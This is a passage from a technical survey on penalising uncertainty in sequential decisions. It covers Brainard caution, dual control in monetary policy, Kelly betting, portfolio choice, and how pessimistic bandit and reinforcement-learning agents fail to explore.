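| 3 | 0.104 | 9.05 | 0.125 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 9.28 | 0.095 | 8.41 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 9.42 | 0.075 | 8.70 |

By the fifth period, the penalised agent's action is 0.72 smaller than the unpenalised agent's. The penalised agent would choose 8.91 if it had the unpenalised agent's data, so about 0.21 of the gap comes from having learned less. The rest is the direct effect of the penalty.

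Even so, the penalised agent keeps learning, because it never chooses zero. This depends on $\beta$ being the only unknown. If the agent also doesn't know what would happen without any action, it has to estimate an intercept as well as a slope. In Wieland's model the variance of the slope estimate is then $\sigma^2/\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2$, where $\bar a$ is the average past action. The agent learns about the slope from variation in its actions, so repeating the same large action doesn't help.

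Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* gives an example in which an agent may never learn the right action. The agent wants an outcome of 0 and knows that the average outcome is either $4-x$ or $-1+x$, where $x$ is its action. The right action is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely, the action with the lowest expected loss this period is 2.5. But both formulas give an average of 1.5 there, so the agent can't learn from the outcome which is true, and if it only looks one period ahead, it will choose 2.5 forever.

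A penalty draws the agent towards this point. An agent that gives the first formula a probability of 90% would choose 3.7 without a penalty, where the two predictions differ by 2.4. With a penalty equal to the posterior variance of the mean outcome, it would choose 3.38, where they differ by 1.76. With Gaussian noise, the expected evidence for the true formula is proportional to the square of this difference, so the penalty reduces it by 46%. The penalty is lowest where the candidate models predict the same result, and an action there can't show which model is true.

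### Caution and probing in dual control

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this conflict in the early 1960s under the name "dual control". A controller has to steer a system while learning how it responds. Steering well under uncertainty often requires small actions (caution), but learning requires larger or more varied ones (probing). The risk-neutral Bayesian policy weighs both, and in the 1970s Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse developed approximations to it that engineers and economists could use for larger systems.

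Amman and Tucci (2018), in *How active is active learning*, use an approximation from this tradition that separates the expected cost of the first action $u$ into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if the current estimate were exactly right. The cautionary part includes a term in $vu^2$, where $v$ is the posterior variance of the system's response, much like the extra term in Brainard's problem. The probing part is proportional to

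$$(\phi_2u+\phi_3)^2\left(\frac1v+\frac{u^2}{q}\right)^{-1},$$

where $q$ is the noise variance and $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ depend on the system and its starting point. The second factor is the posterior variance after the action, and a larger action reduces it. The first factor measures how much the remaining uncertainty will cost, and this can also depend on the action.

An uncertainty penalty adds to the cautionary part. If the agent's plan accounts for future updates to its posterior, the penalty can also increase the benefit of probing, because probing reduces later variance and therefore later penalties. This second effect disappears if the agent plans as though its posterior were frozen.

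### Monetary policy experiments

A central bank faces this problem when it tries to reduce inflation. In Wieland's 1998 model, it can do so only by raising unemployment through higher interest rates. The bank doesn't know the slope of the relationship between unemployment and inflation (the Phillips curve), or the natural rate of unemployment, at which inflation stays steady.

Wieland compares three rules. The certainty-equivalent rule treats the estimates as exact. The cautionary rule minimises expected loss in the current period, allowing for uncertainty but ignoring what the bank will learn. The optimal rule also accounts for the benefit of learning, so it is the risk-neutral Bayesian policy.

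In one of his examples, inflation is one percentage point above target. The bank estimates that each extra point of unemployment reduces inflation by 0.5 points, with a variance of 0.16. Under the certainty-equivalent rule, the bank raises unemployment by 2 points and interest rates by 4. Under the cautionary rule, it raises interest rates by only 2.1 points and expects inflation to take about four years to return to target instead of one.

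Most of the reduction, 1.6 points, is Brainard's effect. The other 0.3 points come from uncertainty about the intercept and slope together. The bank can predict inflation most precisely when unemployment is at its past average of 5.6%, so the cautionary rule moves policy towards that average, which need not mean doing less. Even with inflation on target, the bank would aim for unemployment of about 5.84% rather than the estimated natural rate of 6%.

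Wieland then computed the optimal rule numerically for a bank that cares only about inflation, with a discount factor of 0.95. This rule was always more aggressive than the cautionary rule, but usually less aggressive than the certainty-equivalent one. But when the slope was very uncertain (an estimate only 1.5 times its standard error) and inflation was close to target, the bank moved unemployment by more than it would have if it had been sure of its estimates.

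Probing matters most near the target because a cautious bank intervenes little there and so learns little. Far from the target, even the cautionary rule moves unemployment a lot, so the bank learns without probing. With a discount factor of 0.75, the bank cared less about the future and experimented less, and the optimal rule stayed between the other two.

In *Comparison of policy functions from optimal learning and adaptive control frameworks*, Amman and Kendrick (2014) studied Beck and Wieland's 2002 model, which allows the response to policy to change over time. Beck and Wieland's optimal rule is S-shaped, while the cautionary and certainty-equivalent rules are straight lines. Amman and Kendrick got the same shape and ordering with a dual control approximation. If the response keeps changing, old data go out of date, and the bank may need to experiment again. In *Learning and Control*,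 Wieland (1999) reports preliminary results in which the decision-maker experiments repeatedly despite the losses and fluctuations this causes.

Amman and Tucci tested a system in which deviations fade by themselves and the objective penalises the use of control. They found that very high uncertainty makes the optimal action stronger near the target and relatively weaker far from it. Their approximation was usually less active than the optimal rule. When the estimated response was less than a tenth of its standard error, the approximation sometimes pushed the system in the opposite direction to learn about it.

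How much an agent loses by not probing depends on whether it can get stuck. For *Learning by Doing*, Wieland ran 1,000 simulations of an agent that was unsure of both an intercept and a slope. A passive agent chose the best action for the current period and updated its beliefs afterwards. An optimal learner with a discount factor of 0.95 also took the value of information into account.

| | Passive | Optimal learning |
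| --- | --- | --- |
| Action still off by more than 1 after 20 periods | 11% | 0.8% |
| Action still off by more than 1 after 40 periods | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Average discounted payoff | −63.2 | −43.7 |

The passive agent had no uncertainty penalty. Wieland also tried directly penalising the action in proportion to its square. With a weight of 0.3 on this penalty, 38% of the passive runs were still off by more than 1 after 20 periods, compared with 3.2% for an optimal learner with a discount factor of 0.75. An uncertainty penalty would act in the same direction, but its effect would probably be smaller because it would shrink as the agent learned.

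These results contrast with Edward Prescott's 1972 finding that passive and optimal policies differ little unless the estimated slope is statistically insignificant. Wieland attributes the contrast to the number of unknowns. Prescott's agent was unsure only of the slope, so its actions could not keep confirming a wrong belief. In Wieland's 1998 model, the bank is unsure of both parameters but still learns them eventually under all three rules, because new inflation shocks keep forcing it to change its policy.

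This risk may arise in practice. In *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, Wieland (1999) simulated the uncertainty that followed German reunification. A policy that separated learning from control could leave money growth and inflation too high for a long time, as they were after reunification. Optimal learning made this less likely.

The case for experimenting is weaker in some other models. Svensson (2003), commenting on work by Beck and Wieland, cites a model by Ellison and Valla in which the optimal learner acts even less aggressively than the cautionary rule prescribes. Svensson and Williams (2008) found that learning is not always beneficial in their model, partly because the public learns the same things as the central bank.

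### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Even without any value from learning, uncertainty can make the best action larger. It depends on what the unknown quantity multiplies. Suppose inflation is $x$ above target and the bank can remove $a$ of this at a cost of $a^2$. The remaining gap costs $(x-a)^2$ now. A fraction $\gamma$ of it persists into the next period and costs $\gamma^2(x-a)^2$. If $\gamma$ has mean $g$ and variance $s_\gamma^2$, the best action is

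$$a=x\,\frac{1+g^2+s_\gamma^2}{2+g^2+s_\gamma^2}.$$

For $x=10$ and $g=1$, this is 6.67 when the bank knows $\gamma$ and 7.5 when $s_\gamma=1$. The uncertainty now applies to the part of the problem that the bank leaves alone, so the bank should leave less of it alone. Svensson notes that in Söderström's 2002 model, a bank that allows for uncertainty is sometimes more aggressive than one that ignores it.

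A correlation between the response and the noise can have the same effect. If their covariance is $c$, Brainard's solution becomes $(by^*-c)/(b^2+s^2)$. In the example with $b=1$, $s=0.5$ and $y^*=10$, noise with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of −0.8 with $\beta$ gives $c=-4$ and an action of 11.2. The larger action is a hedge because the response tends to be strong when the noise term is low.

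The form of the penalty also matters. The penalty that reduced the action from 8 to 6.67 applied to uncertainty about the outcome, whereas most of the scores in the previous section apply to uncertainty about expected reward. In Brainard's example, subtracting one posterior standard deviation of expected reward gives an action of about 7.7. A worst-case rule that allows for any $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.5 gives 10, the same as ignoring uncertainty. With $a=10$ the mean outcome lies between 5 and 15, so it misses the target by at most 5. With $a=8$ it could be as low as 4, a miss of 6. The worst-case rule removes the caution that came from the quadratic loss. Wieland cites work by von zur Muehlen and by Sargent in which guarding against the worst case similarly leads to more aggressive policy.

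Other people's reactions can also be a reason to act more strongly. Wieland describes a model by Caplin and Leahy in which a central bank tries to end a recession with a small interest rate cut. Investors expect further cuts and wait for them, so the small cut may achieve nothing.

"Cautious" can be ambiguous. Svensson considers a bank that can offset a shock to output by letting inflation move. Suppose the estimated effect of inflation on output is 1, its variance is 0.25 and the bank puts a weight of 0.25 on inflation. If the bank ignores the uncertainty, it moves inflation by 0.8 for each unit of the shock and leaves 0.2 of the shock in output. If it allows for the uncertainty, it moves inflation by 0.67 and leaves 0.33 in output. Allowing for the uncertainty therefore makes the bank more cautious about inflation but less cautious about output.

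### Investment positions

An investor's position also multiplies an uncertain quantity. Suppose each unit invested earns an unknown mean return $\mu\sim N(m,s^2)$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A mean-variance investor scores a position $a$ by its expected gain minus $\lambda/2$ times its variance, which gives

$$am-\frac\lambda2a^2(\sigma^2+s^2),\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{m}{\lambda(\sigma^2+s^2)}.$$

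This investor dislikes both kinds of uncertainty equally. To penalise posterior uncertainty more heavily, it could put a larger weight on $s^2$.

For shares over a single year, this makes little difference. Suppose the expected return above cash is 5%, its yearly standard deviation is 20%, and the investor has 25 years of data, which makes $s=4\%$. With $\lambda=2$, the investor would put 62.5% of its wealth into shares if it knew the mean return, and 60.1% if it had to estimate the mean from the data. Doubling the weight on $s^2$ reduces the 60.1% to 57.9%.

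The effect is much larger when the investor makes an early commitment that it can't revise for many years. Over $T$ years, the noise partly averages out, but an error in the estimate of $\mu$ repeats every year. Ignoring compounding, the variance from noise is $T\sigma^2$ and the variance from not knowing $\mu$ is $T^2s^2$. The best fixed position is then $m/\big(\lambda(\sigma^2+Ts^2)\big)$. For 25 years this is 31%, or 21% with double weight on posterior uncertainty.

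Grant (2025) finds that even modest doubts about return forecasts substantially reduce how much people should invest. He offers this as a partial explanation of the equity premium puzzle, which is that shares have earned more than standard models of risk aversion can easily account for. In the one-year formula, doubt has such a large effect only if it also lowers $m$. For example, an investor who discounts a forecast by half takes half the position.

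### Kelly bets

A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion stakes the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. At even odds, with a known chance $p$ of winning, the bettor chooses $f$ to maximise

$$p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f),$$

and the solution is $f=2p-1$. If $p$ is unknown, the bettor averages this expression over the posterior. Since the expression is linear in $p$, averaging just replaces $p$ with the posterior mean $\bar p$, and the best bet is $2\bar p-1$.

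The spread of the posterior therefore doesn't affect the first bet. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and sees one head has a Beta(2, 1) posterior with $\bar p=2/3$, and should bet a third of their wealth on heads. Someone with a Beta(200, 100) posterior should bet the same. The spread does affect later bets. If the next toss is a tail, the first bettor stops betting, while the second still bets 32.9%.

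Browne and Whitt (1996) proved in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* that this holds for repeated bets, with a stake linear in the posterior mean. The logarithm turns the growth of wealth into a sum with one term per round, and the bettor sees every result whatever the stake. So the bettor has no reason to bet more to learn, or less because of what later results might reveal.

Many gamblers nevertheless bet only part of the Kelly amount. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, argue that bettors should shrink their bets when they have only an estimate of $p$, and found that doing so improved results in simulations and on tennis betting data. A small-edge approximation shows why. Let $e=2p-1$ be the true edge, and suppose the bettor has an unbiased estimate $\hat e$ with error variance $\tau^2$. A bet of $f$ produces expected growth of about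 $fe-f^2/2$. If the bettor stakes $k\hat e$, average growth over the possible estimates is

$$ke^2-\frac{k^2}{2}(e^2+\tau^2),\qquad\text{so the best fraction is}\qquad k=\frac{e^2}{e^2+\tau^2}.$$

This is Brainard's formula again. If the true $p$ is 55% and the bettor estimates it from 100 past results, then $e=0.1$, $\tau^2\approx0.0099$ and $k$ is almost exactly a half. In practice the bettor doesn't know $e$, so they have to estimate the shrinkage as well.

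The two results are compatible because Baker and McHale's bettor starts from a raw estimate, whereas Browne and Whitt's starts from a posterior mean, which the prior has usually already shrunk. If the bettor's prior for the edge is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01, the posterior mean is about half the raw estimate. Halving it again would add a penalty on uncertainty. Relatedly, Morse shows that staking a fraction $k$ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount after mixing one's own probability with the bookmaker's, with weight $k$ on one's own.

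*Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for smaller bets because betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little. This is true of large edges. With $p=75\%$ the Kelly bet is 50%, and betting 80% reduces expected log growth by 0.092, while betting 20% reduces it by 0.050. But this matters only if estimation errors scatter the bets around the right amount. A bettor who averages over a posterior has already accounted for the harm of overbetting. However, Chu, Wu and Swartz found in *Modified Kelly Criterion* that different loss functions can lead to markedly different stakes, all below the original Kelly amount in the cases they studied.

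A real uncertainty penalty can cut a bet by much more than half. For any positive stake, expected log growth rises with $p$, so a bettor who judges stakes by the lower $\alpha$ quantile of that growth should bet as if $p$ equalled its own lower $\alpha$ quantile. With a posterior mean of 55% and about 100 results' worth of evidence, the 5% quantile of $p$ is roughly 47%, so the bettor doesn't bet. The bettor would need about 270 results with the same average to justify any bet. With 1,000 results, the stake would be 4.8% of wealth, compared with 10% without the penalty.

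### How expected learning changes the first position

The logarithm is a special case. Michael Brennan showed in 1998 that expecting to learn more about the mean return of shares can change the size of an investor's starting position. Investors who are more risk-averse than a logarithmic investor start with a smaller position, and less risk-averse investors start with a larger one.

A two-round version of the coin bet shows why. The bettor starts with the Beta(2, 1) posterior and has utility $W^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ from final wealth $W$, where a higher $\gamma$ means more risk aversion and $\gamma=1$ means logarithmic utility. A head in the first round raises $\bar p$ to 3/4, making the second bet favourable, while a tail lowers it to 1/2, making the second bet worthless.

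| Risk aversion | First bet, ignoring future learning | First bet, allowing for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\gamma=0.5$ | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| $\gamma=1$ (logarithm) | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| $\gamma=2$ | 17.2% | 15.5% |

A first bet on heads wins when the toss also improves the bettor's prospects and loses when it worsens them. For $\gamma=2$ this makes the bet less attractive, because it adds wealth where the bettor already expects to do well. For $\gamma=0.5$ it makes the bet more attractive, because the bettor prefers to have more money when there is a better bet to put it on. The bettor sees the coin land whatever the stake, so neither effect is probing. With the Beta(200, 100) posterior, a single toss barely changes $\bar p$, and the first bet for $\gamma=2$ falls by only about 0.03 percentage points.

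## How the penalty discourages exploration

Unlike the bettor in the last example, most learning agents see the result of an action only if they take it. If a penalty on posterior uncertainty stops such an agent from taking an action, the penalty doesn't shrink.

### Two effects of the same spread

The spread of the posterior affects a learning agent's choice in two ways. Suppose a new action's mean reward has posterior $N(0,s^2)$, a safe action pays 0, and one trial reveals $\mu$. Each later period is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)]\approx0.40s$, and all of this is value of information. If the agent also subtracts $k$ posterior standard deviations from the first trial, the new action's score over $T$ periods is

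$$0.40\,s\,(T-1)-k\,s.$$

Doubling $s$ doubles both terms, so the choice depends only on $k$ and $T$. With $k=1$, the trial is worthwhile only if at least three periods follow it.

The balance is worse for exploration when the agent already has a fairly clear favourite. If the posterior mean is $x$ standard deviations above or below the safe reward, the value of information per later period is

$$s\,\big[\varphi(x)-x\,(1-\Phi(x))\big].$$

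At $x=2$ this is about $0.0085s$, or 47 times less than at $x=0$. The penalty is still $ks$.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Many bandit algorithms, such as UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), add a multiple of the uncertainty to an action's estimated value. A lower-bound rule subtracts the same multiple instead.

Take two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The familiar one has averaged 0.5 over 100 trials and the newer one 0.6 over 4 trials. Let the margin be $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ trials:

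| | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar action | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Newer action | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

An agent using upper bounds takes the newer action. If that action's true mean is only 0.4, further trials correct the overestimate by lowering the average and shrinking the margin, and after roughly 25 trials in all the agent goes back to the familiar action. An agent using lower bounds takes the familiar action, whose lower bound rises towards 0.5 as the trials add up. The newer action's lower bound stays at 0.1 because the agent isn't collecting the data that could correct an underestimate. If the newer action's true mean is 0.6, the agent loses 0.1 per period and will almost certainly never find out.

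In a Markov decision process, the quantile level determines the sign. Song and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and plenty of data, scoring by the posterior $\alpha$ quantile shifts the expected value of the next state by an average of about

$$z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. As in the Gaussian case, the penalty becomes a bonus when $\alpha$ is above 1/2. The shift is largest where the agent has been least often. The shifts also accumulate, because a penalty on a distant state lowers the value of every state that leads there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total can be up to nine times the largest single shift.

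*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) compares an uncertainty bonus with an uncertainty penalty in a model of online reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews and choose one of two products, without considering what later customers could learn from their choice. Each product starts with $N_0$ reviews, and each customer judges a product by its average rating plus or minus $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, where $n$ is its number of reviews.

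If all customers are pessimists, the chance that nobody ever picks the better product is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. This holds for any degree of pessimism if the products are close in quality and there are enough initial reviews for that degree. Banihashem and colleagues prove the same bound for customers who go by the plain average. The bound implies that regret grows in proportion to $T$, the number of customers, for both groups. Since it is only a lower bound, pessimists and unbiased customers may still fail at different rates.

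With a fixed amount of optimism, regret still grows linearly in $T$. The better product's first reviews may be so bad that even its upper bound is below the other product's, and then nobody tries it again. The chance of this falls exponentially with $\eta$ but doesn't depend on $T$. In UCB1, $\eta$ grows with $\log T$, which brings regret down to order $\log T$. Optimism helps even if only some customers are optimists, since everyone else can read their reviews.

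In other models, variation from outside the decision rule substitutes for optimism. Banihashem and colleagues cite results in which simply choosing the best-looking option works well when customers differ enough that their ordinary choices cover all the options. The inflation shocks in Wieland's model are another outside source of variation.

These results are about long series of decisions. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) starts with existing data, varies how many decisions remain, and finds that neither upper nor lower bounds work better in every case. An agent with few decisions left has little time to use what it learns.

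### The Gittins index

The Gittins index shows how large a bonus a risk-neutral Bayesian should add. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index is the sure reward $\nu$ per period that makes the agent indifferent between receiving $\nu$ for ever and trying the action now with the right to switch to $\nu$ at any later time.

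If one trial reveals $\mu$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the two offers are equal when

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\gamma}=m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,\nu)].$$

For a Gaussian belief the solution is $\nu=m+k_\gamma s$, where $k_\gamma$ solves $k=\gamma\,[k\Phi(k)+\varphi(k)]$. This is an upper-bound rule. For the new action with $m=0.2$ and $s=1$, the values are:

| Discount factor | $k_\gamma$ | Gittins index |
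| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.72 | 1.92 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, a risk-neutral agent would give up a sure income of 1 per period to try an action that it expects to yield 0.2. The action's index is 1.10, and because the agent is risk-neutral, the 0.90 above the mean is entirely value of information. Subtracting half a standard deviation from the mean would give a score of −0.30, which is 1.40 below the index.

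When trials are noisy, the agent learns more slowly and the bonus is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that for Gaussian bandits the Gittins index approaches a Bayesian upper confidence bound as the agent becomes more patient.

### The new action with a penalty

An agent that applies a penalty can still plan ahead. Take the running example of a safe action and a new one, with $\mu\sim N(0.2,1)$ and $T$ periods. If the first trial shows that $\mu$ is positive, the agent earns $T\mu$ in total. If $\mu$ is negative, the agent stops after one loss and its total is $\mu$. Writing $\mu^+=\max(\mu,0)$ and $\mu^-=\max(-\mu,0)$, the total reward is

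$$X_T=T\mu^+-\mu^-.$$

Its mean is $0.507T-0.307$ and its variance is $0.424T^2+0.311T+0.265$.

We now apply each score to $X_T$. Static and nested measures give the same result here, because nothing remains uncertain after the first trial. The agent tries the new action if the score is above 0, the value of playing safe throughout.

| Score | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ | $T=10$ | Tries from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
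| Mean | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 4.76 | $T=1$ |
| Mean minus 0.5 standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 1.38 | $T=3$ |
| Entropic, $\lambda=0.5$ | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.68 | $T=2$ |
| Entropic, $\lambda=1$ | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.10 | Never |
| 10% quantile | −1.08 | −1.08 | −1.08 | −1.08 | Never |
| 10% CVaR | −1.55 | −1.55 | −1.55 | −1.55 | Never |

A longer horizon does not change the quantile or CVaR score. $X_T$ rises with $\mu$, so its worst 10% of cases are those where $\mu$ is below −1.08. In all of them, the agent tries the action once, takes the loss and stops. The extra periods improve only the good cases, which do not affect either score.

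The quantile agent refuses the action at every horizon when $\alpha$ is below 42%. With one period, the CVaR agent refuses it when $\alpha$ is below 90%, but above 42% its score for the action rises with the horizon. At $\alpha=50\%$, for example, the worst half includes some small positive values of $\mu$, and the CVaR agent tries the action when $T$ is at least 39.

The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation takes the longer horizon into account, but it also penalises larger possible gains. The standard deviation of $X_T$ rises from 1 at $T=1$ to 6.8 at $T=10$, mostly because the possible gain grows, while the possible loss stays the same. The ratio of mean to standard deviation approaches 0.78 as $T$ grows, so an agent that subtracts a full standard deviation ($k=1$) refuses to explore even with a million periods left, although it can lose in only one of them.

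**Entropic score.** This score is positive only if $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda X_T}]$ is below 1. The cases with negative $\mu$ contribute

$$e^{-0.2\lambda+\lambda^2/2}\,\Phi(\lambda-0.2),$$

which doesn't depend on $T$. For $\lambda=1$ this is already 1.064, so no gain can make the score positive. For $\lambda=0.5$ it is 0.634. The positive cases add 0.286 at $T=2$, which gives 0.920, so the agent tries. The limit is at about $\lambda=0.95$, compared with 0.4 for a single period.

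An agent that planned as if its posterior would never change would refuse in all five penalised rows at every horizon. Accounting for future updates changes the choice in two of those rows, the one with a penalty of half a standard deviation and the one with the entropic score at $\lambda=0.5$.

An agent that refuses a trial here will never accept one, because it starts the next period with the same posterior and one fewer period in which to benefit from a trial. Noisier trials make exploration even less attractive. If each trial adds noise of variance 1, the value of information from the first trial falls from 0.307 to 0.193 per later period, while the posterior uncertainty before that trial stays the same.

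### Bandits under ambiguity aversion

Economists have studied related questions in work on ambiguity aversion. One approach gives the agent a set of priors instead of one. The agent evaluates each plan under the prior that gives that plan the lowest expected utility.

In the running example, suppose the agent allows any prior mean between $0.2-d$ and $0.2+d$, with standard deviation 1. Trying is worth less when the prior mean is lower, so the agent uses the lowest mean, $0.2-d$. With only one period left, it refuses if $d$ is above 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no final period, the worst-case index is $0.2-d+0.90$, so the agent tries unless $d$ is above 1.10. This agent is much more willing to explore than one using the 10% quantile, because it still averages over good and bad outcomes within each prior.

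*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) proves that a version of the Gittins index remains optimal for this kind of agent. The incentive to try an action falls with the ambiguity about that action and rises with the ambiguity about the others. So ambiguity aversion can encourage an agent to try an action if the alternatives are even more ambiguous.

Under some forms of worst-case reasoning, an index policy is no longer optimal. In *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems*, for example, an imaginary opponent changes the reward distributions to minimise the agent's total expected profit. The opponent's best response makes the value of each action depend on the others, so the agent can no longer evaluate them separately. The paper does derive performance bounds for a robust version of the index.

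*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) gives a formula for the effect on exploration. An agent, such as a doctor, chooses between a conventional treatment with known return $r$ and a new one whose return $\theta$ is either low ($\theta_L$) or high ($\theta_H$). The agent believes that $\theta$ is high with probability $p$ and learns about it by using the new treatment, whose results include random shocks of volatility $\sigma$. The agent also doubts its model of the shocks and prepares for an unfavourable alternative. A parameter $a$ determines how heavily departures from the original model are penalised, and a lower $a$ means more ambiguity aversion.

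This adds a fixed cost of $\sigma^2\delta/2a$ to each unit of time spent on the new action, where $\delta$ is the discount rate. The agent uses the new action only when $p$ is above

$$\bar p=\frac{(\ell-1)\,\eta}{\ell-\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{r-\theta_L+\sigma^2\delta/2a}{\theta_H-\theta_L},$$

where $\eta$ now stands for the probability at which an agent that ignored learning would be indifferent, and $\ell$ is the root above 1 of $\ell(\ell-1)=2\delta\sigma^2/(\theta_H-\theta_L)^2$. Pourbabaee calls $\eta$ a lower bound on the cut-off, but by this formula it is an upper bound.

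With his illustrative values ($r=0.2$, returns of 0 or 1, $\delta=0.9$, $\sigma=0.4$), the cut-offs are:

| | Ignoring learning | Allowing for learning | Also with free outside information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ambiguity aversion | 20% | 4.5% | 15% |
| $a=0.14$ | 71% | 32% | 64% |

Ambiguity aversion raises the cut-off from 4.5% to 32%. Learning still has considerable value, since the cut-off would be 71% without it. But if $a$ is below 0.09, the penalty exceeds 0.8, and the agent would refuse the new action even if it were sure that $\theta$ was high.

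That last result shows how this model differs from a penalty on posterior uncertainty. Pourbabaee's agent has a single prior about $\theta$ but faces ambiguity about the shocks. The penalty for this ambiguity doesn't depend on $p$, so it stays the same however much the agent learns, whereas a penalty on posterior uncertainty would shrink with each trial.

The final column adds an expert who provides a continuous noisy signal about $\theta$ (with volatility 0.3) whatever the agent does. The agent can then wait for good news while using the safe action, so it requires more confidence before it switches. This happens with or without ambiguity aversion, because the expert's signal makes experimenting less necessary.

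Agents who are reluctant to experiment can still value information. Anderson (2012) shows that ambiguity-averse agents have lower Gittins indexes than is optimal, so they seem to undervalue what they would learn by experimenting. The paper also shows that they are willing to pay more for information than ambiguity-neutral agents are.

The running example can produce the same pattern. With $T=3$, a risk-neutral agent would accept a loss of up to 0.31 to learn $\mu$ before choosing, because that is the expected loss it would avoid by knowing $\mu$. The agent that subtracts half a standard deviation would accept up to 0.45. The agent using the 10% quantile or 10% CVaR would accept no loss, because in its worst 10% of cases, learning $\mu$ would only lead it to choose the safe option, which it would have chosen anyway.

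Ambiguity aversion may be one reason people explore too little. *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* reports that earlier laboratory and field studies found that people searched too little, perhaps because of risk aversion or the cost of searching. Too little search is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity aversion unless an experiment separates these causes.

### A self-confirming trap

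In the running example, an agent that refuses may have been right about $\mu$. Song and colleagues construct a case where an agent can keep making the same poor choice forever, even though it updates its posterior correctly after every step.

The agent starts in a state where a safe action gives a reward of $c$ and returns it to the same state. It can instead probe, which gives 0 in that period and moves it to one of two new states. The new state shows whether the environment is good or bad. From either state, the agent can go back to receiving $c$ per period, or it can take a gamble that gives 0 at first, then 1 per period forever in the good environment or 0 forever in the bad one.

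Let the discount factor be 0.9, let $c=0.3$, and suppose the agent thinks the environment is good with probability 0.8. Playing safe for ever is worth $0.3/0.1=3$. Probing leads to one of two results:

- In the good environment, the agent gambles and receives 1 per period from the third period on. This is worth $0.9^2/0.1=8.1$.
- In the bad environment, it returns to earning 0.3 after losing one payment. This is worth $0.9\times3=2.7$.

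The expected value of probing is $0.8\times8.1+0.2\times2.7=7.02$, so a risk-neutral Bayesian probes at once. The most it can lose is 0.3.

Now suppose the agent uses a lower quantile with $\alpha$ of at most 20% and plans with a frozen posterior. Its plan still gives the bad environment a probability of 20% after probing, so it scores the later gamble at 0 and expects to play safe instead. That makes probing worth 2.7. Playing safe from the start is worth 3, so the agent does that.

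The safe action has the same result in both environments, so the posterior doesn't change, and the agent solves the same problem at the next step and makes the same choice. Song and colleagues measure regret as the gap in discounted future value, summed over all steps. If the environment is good, each step adds $8.1-3=5.1$, so the regret after $T$ steps is $5.1T$.

Letting the agent foresee what it will learn does not solve the problem. The agent would then know that it will gamble only in the good environment, so probing is worth 8.1 there and 2.7 otherwise. But the lower quantile of these two values is 2.7 for any $\alpha$ up to 20%, so the agent still plays safe.

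With other penalties, foresight makes the trap smaller but doesn't remove it:

| Score | Never probes, posterior frozen | Never probes, foreseeing its learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower quantile | $\alpha\le20\%$ | $\alpha\le20\%$ |
| CVaR | $\alpha\le31.8\%$ | $\alpha\le21.2\%$ |
| Mean minus $k$ standard deviations | $k\ge1.07$ | $k\ge1.86$ |

The improvement comes from the second decision. A frozen planner penalises the gamble as if the environment were still unknown. An agent with foresight knows that this uncertainty will be gone by then, so it penalises only the difference between 8.1 and 2.7. In the bottom row, the mean is 7.02 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so probing beats the safe value of 3 when $k$ is below $4.02/2.16=1.86$.

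The size of the possible gain has no effect on the quantile agent. If the good environment yielded 1,000 per period instead of 1, the agent would still refuse to risk 0.3. Even an agent that was 95% sure the environment was good would stay in the trap if it used the 5% quantile.

The agent gets trapped only if the safe action reveals nothing. The cautious gambler in the Bayesian risk model escaped because it could see the result of a round without betting on it. Here the agent can escape only with outside data or a different rule, such as the rising quantile level that Song and colleagues propose.

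### Fixed quantiles in RiverSwim

Song and colleagues also tested fixed quantiles in RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration with 6 or 10 states in a row. The agent starts at the left end, where it can collect a reward of 0.005 per step, and there is a much larger reward at the right end. Moving left always works, but the result of moving right is uncertain, so the agent has to keep trying for some time before it learns what the right end is worth.

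The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, quantile levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 100 runs of each method. Each plan held the current posterior fixed.

With 6 states, the agent using the 0.1 quantile stayed near the left end. Its average reward remained close to 0.005, and it had the highest regret of the three agents. The agent using the 0.5 quantile reached the states near the right end more often and earned more. With 10 states, all three agents stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time.

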